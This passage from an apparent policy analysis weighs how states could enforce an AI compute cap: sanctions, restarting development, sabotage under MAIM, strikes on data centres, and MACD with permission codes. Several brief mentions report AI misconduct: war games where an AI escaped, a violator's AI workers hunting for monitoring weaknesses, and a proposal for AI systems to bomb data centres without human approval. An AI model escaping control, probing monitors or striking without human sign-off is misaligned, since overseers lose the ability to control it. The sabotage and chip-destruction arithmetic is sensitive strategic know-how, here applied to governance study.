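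A country can't punish a later violation with controls it already applies. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept permanent second place, and that the United States should be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. If that threat took the form of chip controls and led to a deal, the United States could relax the controls when the deal began and restore them after a violation. But any chips China bought in the meantime would keep running, so relaxing the controls would also shorten China's breakout time.

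### Why a great power is a harder target than Iran

The United States and China can each veto Security Council sanctions against themselves. The Iran deal's snapback procedure got around the Russian and Chinese vetoes, but its target, Iran, had no veto. A great power is unlikely to sign a treaty that lets others sanction it without its consent unless its main rival accepts the same terms.

China also controls supplies that other countries need. According to the review of the AI Futures Project's plan, it leads the United States in producing rare earths, most other metals, batteries and electrical transformers. It has used this position several times. On December 3, 2024, one day after Washington tightened chip controls, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips, infrared optics and ammunition. In April 2025, China responded to new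 American tariffs within two days by requiring export licences for seven rare earths. By late May, shortages had interrupted production at Ford and Suzuki.

China extended its rare-earth controls that October, and President Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff. Each government had found that it could hurt the other within weeks, and they agreed to a one-year truce three weeks after the Chinese announcement.

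The dispute of November 2026 followed the same pattern. Two days after BIS announced the remote-access rule, China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States enforced it (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*). A deadline in the minerals deal was approaching (Stan, 2026, *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs*). China then extended its pause on the gallium, germanium and antimony restrictions, and held off on retaliating while it waited to see how strictly Washington would apply the rule. Xi wants stable relations before a leadership congress in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

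China may gain more from threatening retaliation than from carrying it out. Rhodium Group expects fear of retaliation to keep the United States from fully committing to strict controls. After a treaty violation, the same fear would tempt governments to delay their response by asking for more evidence. Domestic lobbying would add to the delay, and Forethought notes that Nvidia has already persuaded the American government to lift some export controls.

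The United States would be even harder to punish. American companies design most of the world's AI chips, and much of the world's trade uses the dollar. China could withhold minerals, but that wouldn't stop data centres that are already running. Economic pressure is therefore least likely to stop an open American breakout, which is also the fastest kind on current numbers.

### Resuming development

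A government can resume its own AI development without winning a vote in any council or persuading allies to give up trade and companies to give up customers. In the United States, it would only have to lift a restriction that most of the developers never wanted. On the earlier estimates, the five leading American developers would together need about two months to train a model of 10^27 FLOP and about eight months to train one of 2 × 10^28 FLOP. China would need about five and a half months to train the smaller model if it could link all its known chips.

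Resuming development can keep a violator from finishing first, though it doesn't slow the violator's run. A secret project with 100,000 H100-equivalents would need at least 15 months to train the smaller model from scratch. If American intelligence discovered it with more than two months to go, American developers could still finish first. A country that expects this has less reason to cheat. The option to resume also makes a cap easier to sign, because a government risks less by stopping.

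The usual objection is that resuming development restarts the race that the cap was meant to stop. How serious this is depends on what the governments fear. Building the same model first may protect a government whose main fear is a rival's dominance. But if the fear is losing control of the AI, a second project adds another chance of disaster, and the responding government would be developing a system it had itself called too dangerous to build.

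The new race could also be worse than the old one. It would be faster if chips had piled up while the cap was in force, and Forethought adds that Plan A would leave the United States with a far smaller lead over China. The AI Futures Project intends dozens of companies worldwide to reach the frontier during the deal, and any of them might join the race. MIRI warns that countries with their own hardware may abandon the agreement if they doubt that anyone can stop a violator.

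A restart on a false alarm would destroy a working agreement. Gan's payoffs give a rough idea of how certain a government should be. If the other side really is cheating, a government gains 0.4 by restarting instead of continuing to pause (1.0 against 0.6). If the alarm is false, it loses 1.5 (1.0 against 2.5). It should therefore restart only if

probability of cheating ≥ 1.5 ÷ (1.5 + 0.4) = 79%

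Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the exact percentage means little. But whenever peace is worth much more than a race, a government needs strong evidence before it restarts development, and collecting that evidence takes time.

Treaty law could also delay or prevent a state from resuming development. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty required six months' notice of withdrawal, as Finke notes, and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days. In Article XV, Scher and colleagues propose 12 months, during which the departing country must remove or disable its large chip clusters, so it would have no large clusters left to restart with. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a party suspend a treaty after a serious breach by another, but a suspected violator would deny the breach. A compute cap that relies on the threat to restart should therefore state who may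 resume development, on what evidence and how far.

A partial restart might avoid some of the damage. The agreement could let other parties train models up to the level the violator is thought to have reached, with inspectors still present. They would have to stop again once the violator gave up its model and chips. This would limit the violator's advantage without removing every restriction. But a partial restart would be hard to reverse, because researchers would keep what they had learned and companies would lobby to continue.

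On balance, the threat to resume is most useful to a leading country facing a small, secret project and least useful against an open breakout by an equal, who could finish before anyone caught up. Even supporters of these agreements expect some to end in a race. *A short summary of ai 2040 plan a* quotes the Plan A team's view that its stricter alternative, Plan S, would "plausibly collapse within a decade or so".

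### Twelve months, three months and two weeks

The next table gives timelines for the responses, starting from the first credible sign of a violation. The dates for diplomacy and sanctions are illustrative and based on the drafts and precedents above. The last three rows give the latest date on which a country could restart development from scratch and still finish at the same time as the violator.

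| Response | 12 months of warning | 3 months of warning | 2 weeks of warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private demand for an explanation | week 1 | days 1–2 | first hours |
| Challenge inspection | week 2, with time for return visits | week 1 | days 1–2 |
| Public accusation and emergency meetings | months 2–4, after confirmation | week 2, perhaps on incomplete evidence | first days |
| Sanctions | by month 4, leaving about 8 months to work | week 3, leaving about 10 weeks | only as a threat |
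| Cutting off cloud access | with the sanctions | week 1 | first days, if the order is ready |
| Cutting off new chips and equipment | slight effect on the run | almost none | none |
| American restart, 10^27 FLOP | month 10 | end of month 1 | too late |
| American restart, 2 × 10^28 FLOP | month 4 | too late | too late |
| Chinese restart, 10^27 FLOP | month 6 | too late | too late |

With 12 months of warning, governments could try the responses in order, but confirming a hidden site might take up to three of those months. If the violator was aiming for the larger model, the United States would have to decide in month 4 whether to resume development, before sanctions had time to work. Iraq's experience suggests that even the remaining eight months might not be enough.

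With 3 months of warning, governments would have to do almost everything at once. They would choose sanctions while inspectors were still collecting evidence, and the United States would have to decide within a month whether to resume development. A violator could use up most of that month by disputing the inspection.

Two weeks leaves time for only one demand, that the violator stop the run and admit inspectors immediately. Governments have settled a crisis that quickly before. President Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles in Cuba on October 16, 1962, and Nikita Khrushchev agreed to remove them on October 28. But Kennedy had six days to choose a response in secret, and he backed his demand with a naval blockade and the threat of an attack. Cutting off rented computing power is the only economic measure that would work within two weeks.

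### What governments could agree in advance

Preparation would save the most time before an inspection. The agreement could adopt the rule for chemical-weapons inspections, which proceed unless a large majority votes against them, and exclude the suspected country from the vote. Governments could approve lists of inspectors when they sign, as Article X already provides. They could also agree that a suspected site must stop training until inspectors have visited, and that refusing inspectors access counts as a violation.

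Sanctions take longer because countries have to agree on a list and on who bears the cost. They could draft the legal orders beforehand, as Western governments did in the months before February 2022, and promise to compensate members that depend on the violator for minerals or trade. Cloud companies could keep an up-to-date list of customers to disconnect. Stockpiles of rare earths and other metals would make retaliation less frightening, though they take years to build.

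The parties could also agree, before any crisis, on what evidence of a violation would be enough to justify a response. Scholefield and colleagues discuss a proposal by a researcher named Righetti to design tests of AI models by "thinking backwards" from a result that would convince policymakers to pause development. The parties could apply the same method to violations. For instance, they could decide whether an unregistered cluster above a certain size justifies sanctions without proof of what it was computing.

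Automatic measures save time but can punish an innocent country. MIRI describes a compromise in the draft treaty for a different decision, changing the limits on training and hardware. If waiting would endanger security, the treaty's technical body can change them at once, for 30 days unless the council objects. Governments could handle halted runs, inspections and cloud suspensions the same way, because they can reverse all three within days with modest losses. Sanctions and restarting development do more lasting damage, so they should still require a decision by political leaders. Leaders could prepare by rehearsing these decisions with the evidence they are likely to have.

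## Sabotage, military strikes and agreed destruction of compute

Most responses other than force are too slow. With two weeks of warning, states cannot rely on any diplomatic or economic measure to halt a run on the violator's own hardware, but a cyberattack or a missile might halt it. Force was also part of the reasoning behind Iran's one-year breakout time. Gary Samore valued the year because it left ample time to destroy the facility. In June 2025, American forces bombed three Iranian sites in 25 minutes.

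Two proposals use force as their main safeguard. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects without a treaty allowing it. Mutually assured compute destruction (MACD) is part of a treaty that has each side put its data centres where the other can destroy them.

### MAIM and its ladder of attacks

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, introduced Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in March 2025 as a form of deterrence resembling nuclear mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that a state close to superintelligence threatens its rivals because it could use the system to dominate them, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Rivals therefore have good reason to disable the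 project before it finishes, and a government that expects this has less reason to begin.

They believe the great powers are already in this situation, because AI projects are easy to spy on and damage. Governments don't have to negotiate it, only recognise it. Their example of an escalation ladder runs from spying to open conflict. The last column of the table adds the probable effect on a training run.

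| Step | Examples from *Superintelligence Strategy* | Probable effect on a run |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | reading developers' messages, breaking into their phones and offices | none, but it shows what to attack |
| Covert sabotage | stealing the model, degrading the training, making chips fail more often | slower or worse training, perhaps without the victim noticing |
| Overt cyberattack | deleting code, attacking data centres or their power plants | a halt until engineers repair the damage |
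| Physical attack | striking data centres or their power plants | a halt of months at that site |
| Wider hostilities | attacking many data centres, threatening targets unrelated to AI | depends on how much survives |

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks will probably be unnecessary. Training results are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong, so engineers might blame a sabotaged run on bad luck. They also doubt that a state could protect its data centres. It could not defend one above ground against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal staff could still get in.

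To keep sabotage from turning into war, they want governments to set out the steps of escalation in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of an invasion. They also want data centres built far from cities, and they want states to agree not to fortify the data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

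MAIM began as an alternative to treaties like a compute cap, but the two fit together quite well. Hendrycks and colleagues dismissed a voluntary moratorium as ineffective because nobody could verify it, and wrote that "without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged". A cap with inspectors would provide that verification, and the threat of sabotage would give a violator something to fear besides sanctions.

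### Objections to MAIM

Detection is a weak point because a government has to know both where a project is and how dangerous it is. Spies may learn that a company is training a large model, but the company's own researchers often don't know what a model can do until they test it. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a state can expect sabotage if any rival believes the state's project poses an unacceptable risk. A nervous government could therefore attack what its rival considers ordinary research, and a bolder one could wait too long while a project advanced in small steps. Hendrycks and colleagues respond that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. A cap would help more, since both sides would watch for the same written limit.

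Timing is harder to fix, because hackers may need months to get into a well-protected network and so have to start long before anyone knows whether a run will be dangerous. The great powers would have to keep hackers hidden inside the networks of each other's AI companies at all times. Hendrycks and colleagues accept something like this, since they want governments to expand their means of cyberattack. But a victim that discovers the hackers will shut them out, possibly just before the attacker needs them, when only a physical attack would be fast enough to replace them.

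An attack also has to come before the training run ends. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 4 terabytes and fits on a few portable drives. Once the violator has copied it, bombing the data centre where it was trained destroys the chips but not the model.

MAIM works best against a few very large data centres, and the leading American projects roughly fit that description today. It works much less well against hidden or scattered chips. A state cannot attack a covert site with 100,000 H100-equivalents until it finds the site, and if the same number were spread over 6,250 sites, an air force could not bomb them all. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI-run inspections to help if development becomes less centralised, though they call the idea speculative.

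The most serious objection is the risk of nuclear escalation. An attack on data centres in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would hit the territory of a nuclear power, whose leaders might not believe that the attacker would stop at data centres. The ladder and the remote sites are meant to reduce this danger. They help if the attack is digital or hits one isolated building, but much less if one strike has to hit dozens of sites at once. China would also struggle to hit that many sites on the American mainland with conventional weapons, so its threat of physical attack is weaker than America's.

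*To MAIM or not to MAIM*, an essay on nuclear deterrence and AI, calls MAIM unrealistic and recommends making AI systems harder to disable, as in ordinary cybersecurity. That would also protect companies from thieves and vandals, but MAIM depends on every project staying vulnerable. States can't fully do both, and most will prefer to protect their own data centres.

### Sabotage in practice: Stuxnet

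Stuxnet, the best-known attack of this kind, was a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant in 2009 and 2010. It changed how fast they spun and hid the change from the operators. Most experts attribute the worm to the United States and Israel, though neither government has admitted it. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that it may have broken about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges.

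Experts still disagree about how much Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear program. Officials in the Obama administration told the *New York Times* that it had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, argued in 2013 that the effect was small, because Iran soon replaced the centrifuges and its output of enriched uranium grew over the same period. Both sides used the same inspection reports, but they disagreed because nobody knows how fast Iran would have expanded without the worm.

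An attacker that had secretly sabotaged a training run would face the same uncertainty with far less time to resolve it. If the sabotage wasted half the computing time at Colossus 2, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take 52 days instead of 26. But the attacker could not be sure of gaining the extra 26 days, because engineers might find the fault in the first week and resume from a saved copy. Leaders would therefore be unwise to postpone other measures in the expectation of that delay. Covert sabotage is a reasonable way to slow a project that is still months from finishing, but it is too unreliable to be a good response to a two-week emergency.

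### Strikes on data centres in the Gulf

The US-Israeli war with Iran provided the first real evidence of what physical attacks do to large cloud data centres. Iranian drones hit several Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in early March 2026. Amazon's cloud division reported structural damage, power loss and, in some places, water damage from firefighting (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military.

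Six months later much of the damage was permanent. On September 15, AWS said that it could not reactivate several of the sites, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). The UAE service is divided into three zones, and AWS could not recover the data that customers had stored only in one of them. The Bahrain service was effectively offline, with damage in more than one zone. AWS was replacing equipment and promised an update "in the coming months", but Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* notes that the company gave no timeline for recovery.

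The customers recovered much sooner than the buildings. Haranas quotes AWS as saying that most customers had re-established their operations in other regions, from backups or by copying data they could still reach. Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026) also reports that customers had to move their work elsewhere.

The strikes are encouraging for a government that wants to stop a training run, because cheap drones disabled expensive data centres for at least half a year, longer than most of the runs in the earlier examples. But they also show that computing work can move. A developer that kept copies of a half-trained model in another country could continue there if it had enough free chips. An attack on a guarded AI campus inside China or the United States would also be much harder, because the sites hit were ordinary cloud data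 centres in small countries that depended on allies for protection. Tom's Hardware reports that the UAE is now considering putting data centres underground, the kind of fortification Hendrycks and colleagues hoped states would renounce.

### How many chips an attacker would have to destroy

Since work can move, the delay depends on how many chips survive and how quickly new ones arrive. The next table starts from the 6.1 million H100-equivalents that the five leading American developers used at the end of 2025. It shows how long two training runs would take after an attack, assuming 40 percent utilisation and perfect links between all surviving chips. In the columns headed "deliveries continue", new chips keep arriving at the pace planned before the attack, which would have tripled the stock in a year.

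| Share of chips destroyed | 10^27 FLOP, no new chips | 10^27 FLOP, deliveries continue | 2 × 10^28 FLOP, no new chips | 2 × 10^28 FLOP, deliveries continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5 days | 5 days | 3 months | 2.7 months |
| 50 percent | 9 days | 9 days | 6 months | 4.3 months |
| 90 percent | 47 days | 32 days | 2.6 years | 6.6 months |
| 99 percent | 16 months | 52 days | 26 years | 7.3 months |

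Destroying 90% of the chips would delay the smaller run by a few weeks. It would delay the larger run by more than two years if the attacker also stopped the supply of new chips. If the supply continued, the delay would be about four months, because an industry that triples its stock every year would replace the lost chips in seven months.

The columns with continuing deliveries are the best case for the victim, because new chips need buildings and power, investors might refuse to fund sites that an enemy has just bombed, and the attacker could strike again. But a government under attack would probably seize all remaining chips and give them to its leading project. After a small attack, that project might have more computing power than it had before.

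Chip factories are the obvious remaining target. TSMC makes nearly all advanced processors, so destroying its plants would cut off supply to almost everyone, including the attacker and many countries uninvolved in the violation. It would also mean war over Taiwan. A strike would be most useful before the violator has the chips it needs, but that is also when the evidence of a violation is weakest.

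Strikes can therefore gain months, or a few years at most. That time would be worth having if other governments used it to negotiate or to finish safety work. But a country that had just lost its data centres would probably build the next ones in bunkers and trust its rivals less.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

The AI Futures Project's Plan A tries to remove the most dangerous part of an attack, which is firing missiles at a nuclear power's homeland. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026, Plan A co-author Daniel Kokotajlo describes two mechanisms for doing this and recommends using both.

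1. **Location.** The United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China builds its own in Canada, next to the United States. If the deal collapses, each country can seize or destroy the other's sites. Kokotajlo expects staff to wreck the chips themselves to keep them out of enemy hands.
2. **Permission codes.** The new chips work only while they keep receiving a code from the rival country. If China stops sending codes, the American chips stop, and the other way round.

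The arrangement covers chips built after the deal begins. It is meant to return everyone to roughly their position before signing, so that chips built in the meantime can't speed up a new race. Each country keeps as many chips in "cold storage" as it held before the deal, and its rival cannot touch these.

That limit matters for warning time because the stored chips could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP within days of being reinstalled and linked, if they included those that American developers already used at the end of 2025. MACD therefore protects against capabilities far beyond the 2026 frontier but offers little protection against those near it. It also does not stop a secret project, whose chips are in neither Mongolia nor Canada and need no codes. The rival could threaten to destroy the violator's declared data centres as punishment, but the hidden run would continue.

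Withholding permission codes is reversible, an advantage that Kokotajlo doesn't stress. A government can withhold them for a week, send inspectors, and restore them if the alarm was false, but it can't undo the bombing of a data centre. How fast withholding codes stops a forbidden run depends on how often the chips need a new one. The run would stop within a day if codes were daily, but if they were monthly, Colossus 2 could finish the 10^27 run on its last code. Requiring codes more often also makes it more likely that a broken cable or a hacker could shut down much of a country's computing.

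The choice of host countries is unsettled. Canadians might well object to a huge complex of foreign data centres that their neighbour has the right to destroy. Kokotajlo replies that other countries would volunteer, because hosting would bring them money and a say in how AI develops. He concedes that the hosts would also gain the power to destroy the data centres, and that talks over who may destroy what could fail.

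### Forethought's three challenges

Forethought doubts that MACD would work when somebody needed it. Its essay sets out three things that would have to go right.

**Detecting the violation within days.** If a violator had spent years accumulating chips, its intelligence explosion might finish before anyone noticed. Even if others caught it halfway, the violator could copy its model and methods out of the data centre just before they attacked, and would begin the next race well ahead. It would also have millions of AI workers looking for weaknesses in the monitoring. Forethought suggests that AI systems everywhere should refuse to help with such searches, but people strengthening the monitoring need to look for the same weaknesses.

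Kokotajlo's answer is the transparency in Plan A, under which the logs of each research data centre would appear on a public website as the work happened, where rival companies and foreign governments could read them. He contrasts this with monthly audits, which would leave a company a month to misbehave between visits. Public logs should expose an openly dangerous experiment quickly, but they would work less well against a violator that falsifies them, which is the case that worries Forethought.

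A violator could try to prevent its chips from being destroyed in time by flying in troops to defend its sites abroad, disrupting the other side's forces, or secretly disabling the codes beforehand. Forethought therefore proposes banning each country's military from the area around its own data centres.

If Europe caught up and became a third major power, it might place some of its data centres within American reach and others within Chinese reach. The United States could then no longer stop a European breakout without China's help, and Europe and China could break out together.

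Forethought worries most about whether a country would choose to attack, because it thinks fear of retaliation would discourage enforcement of the deal. Under MAD, that fear keeps a country from attacking first. Under MACD, the country that has kept its promises has to attack first to enforce the deal, knowing that its rival will destroy its data centres in return.

The other side would also have to destroy far more than some data centres, because a violator that kept its chip factories and robots could soon rebuild. By the late 2030s, those factories and robots would make up most of the physical economy.

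China would have a further reason to hesitate before carrying out its threat. Plan A would let it close much of the American lead in chips by 2040, but the chips in cold storage would be divided as they were before the deal, with 80 percent for the United States and 8 percent for China. If China carried out its threat, it would go from more than half as many chips as the United States to a tenth as many. This also makes the American threat more believable, so MACD would restrain China more than it would restrain the United States.

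Kokotajlo accepts that the costs are enormous and says that they should be. If destroying data centres were cheap, governments would threaten it over tariffs. He wants it to be a last resort against something even worse, with ordinary diplomacy for lesser quarrels. This amounts to a simple condition. A government should carry out the threat only if

reduction in the chance of disaster ≥ cost of mutual destruction ÷ cost of the disaster

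Suppose that losing the data centres, factories and robots would be a fifth as bad as the disaster. The government would destroy them only if it believed this would lower the chance of disaster by at least 20 percentage points. If it thought its rival's project was 90 percent likely to end well, it would not act, because destroying them could lower that chance by at most 10 points.

Kokotajlo himself describes such a case, in which a new American president favours AI, companies report real progress on safety, and the United States starts an intelligence explosion. Other governments have doubts but think things will probably be fine, and are "too chicken" to act. He calls this dangerous but still much better than the present course, because the world would have had several extra years to study the risks and governments would have stayed passive only after judging the danger to be modest. This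 is a fair defence of Plan A as a whole, but it concedes a significant weakness in MACD, since the threat would fail against any violator that could make its project look safe.

In Gan's model, a threat to destroy everyone's chips is believable only if the violator's project looks very deadly or likely to leave its owner in charge of the world. A threat to restart the race is believable only if a race would not be too deadly, so a treaty that contained both threats would cover more cases than one that relied on only one of them.

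Forethought also offers the drastic option of letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. This would remove the hesitation, but one false alarm could wreck two economies. It would also conflict with the agreement between Presidents Trump and Xi, which Treasury Secretary Bessent described in November 2026, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Automatically suspending the permission codes would be better, because governments could reverse it the next day. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he would be "very happy" with a version of Plan A that banned new data centres, which would leave far less to destroy.

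### How warning time changes a crisis

More warning lets leaders wait for better evidence before they attack. Suppose the first sign of a secret project has a one-in-five chance of being right, and that an independent report, such as an intercepted message, would turn up in 80 percent of real cases and 10 percent of false ones. Each such report would then multiply the odds that the project is real by eight.

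| Evidence | Odds that the project is real | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| First sign only | 1 to 4 | 20 percent |
| After one supporting report | 2 to 1 | 67 percent |
| After two supporting reports | 16 to 1 | 94 percent |

If each report takes three weeks, a government with two months can wait until it is 94 percent sure, but one with two weeks has to decide when it is only 20 percent sure. It may think a one-in-five chance of catastrophe is enough to justify an attack, but if it always attacks at 20 percent, four in five of its attacks will hit an innocent country. An innocent country that expects to be attacked on weak evidence has a reason to hide its chips or strike first, and either would look like proof of guilt.

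*To MAIM or not to MAIM* argues that the AI race is already increasing the incentive to strike a competitor's infrastructure first. The incentive is strongest if the attacker can also prevent retaliation. Forethought thinks a competent violator would try to do so by preparing to destroy the other side's data centres as soon as anyone detected its secret project. Safety under MACD therefore depends on each country being able to disable the other's chips even after losing its own. Permission codes should come from several well-protected places, so that one attack could not seize control of them.

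Extra warning time doesn't always make a government feel less rushed. The accusing state can use it to position ships and aircraft and find sites it missed, but the accused state can use it to scatter its chips, move air defences to the site or copy its half-trained model abroad. A hundred H100-equivalents fit in one shipping container, so a site with 100,000 would fill about 1,000 containers, which 20 trucks a day could remove in 50 days. A government that has seven months of warning but expects its target to disappear after two has only two months in which force is useful, and may feel just as rushed as one with two months of warning.

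Freezing activity at the suspected site could ease this problem. If the site has to stop training, and inspectors or cameras can confirm that no chips leave, the accuser loses nothing by waiting. Without a freeze, a longer window favours whichever side uses the time better, often the violator because it knows its own plans.

The limited evidence from exercises suggests that leaders are more likely to act too late than too early. Kokotajlo's group has run about 100 war games in which players act as governments, companies and AI systems. Players often agreed to shut down AI worldwide, but usually too late, after an AI had escaped. In three or four games, the United States or China then carried on in secret with smuggled chips. The games are weak evidence about real leaders, because players risk nothing and the group used many of the games to help write its scenarios. But the results fit the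 history of Iran's nuclear programme, in which governments watched breakout time shrink for six years before anyone bombed the enrichment plants.

### The law on the use of force

The UN Charter forbids states from using force against each other, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, but the United States, China and Russia can each veto that. A state can also defend itself "if an armed attack occurs", and training an AI model is not an armed attack.

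Many governments accept that a state may strike first if an attack is imminent. US Secretary of State Daniel Webster set out the traditional test in 1841, writing that the need must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A long warning time makes this test harder to pass. A government that learns of a violation ten months ahead has other options and time to deliberate, so its legal case for striking is weak until it has tried everything else. But if it waits until the danger is imminent, the model may already be finished.

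In the closest precedent, Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, before the reactor had started operating, and said it was preventing a nuclear weapon. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack but imposed no sanctions. International law also applies to cyberattacks. The Tallinn Manual, an influential study published in 2013, classed Stuxnet as a use of force because it physically damaged the centrifuges. An attack that only corrupted a training run would be harder to classify. Bombing a data centre that also served hospitals and banks would raise further questions about harm to civilians.

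MACD has an advantage over MAIM because consent in advance avoids some of these difficulties. A country that signed Plan A would have agreed to let its rival disable its chips under stated conditions, and the host country would have agreed to the destruction of buildings on its soil. Either might still try to withdraw its consent during a crisis.

Article XII of MIRI's draft treaty goes further by permitting "protective actions" against anyone credibly found to be building superintelligence or about to build it. These actions include cyber operations, seizing chips and military attacks on AI hardware. They must be necessary and proportionate, and must end once the threat is gone. The attacker must publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping. The other parties promise not to treat such an action as aggression or retaliate against it.

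The promise would be most useful among bystanders, who could otherwise be drawn into a war on the violator's side. The violator has already broken the treaty's main rule and may not keep the promise either. Article XII also covers countries that never signed the treaty and so have not consented to it. The parties would still need Security Council authorisation or a claim of self-defence to act lawfully against those countries.
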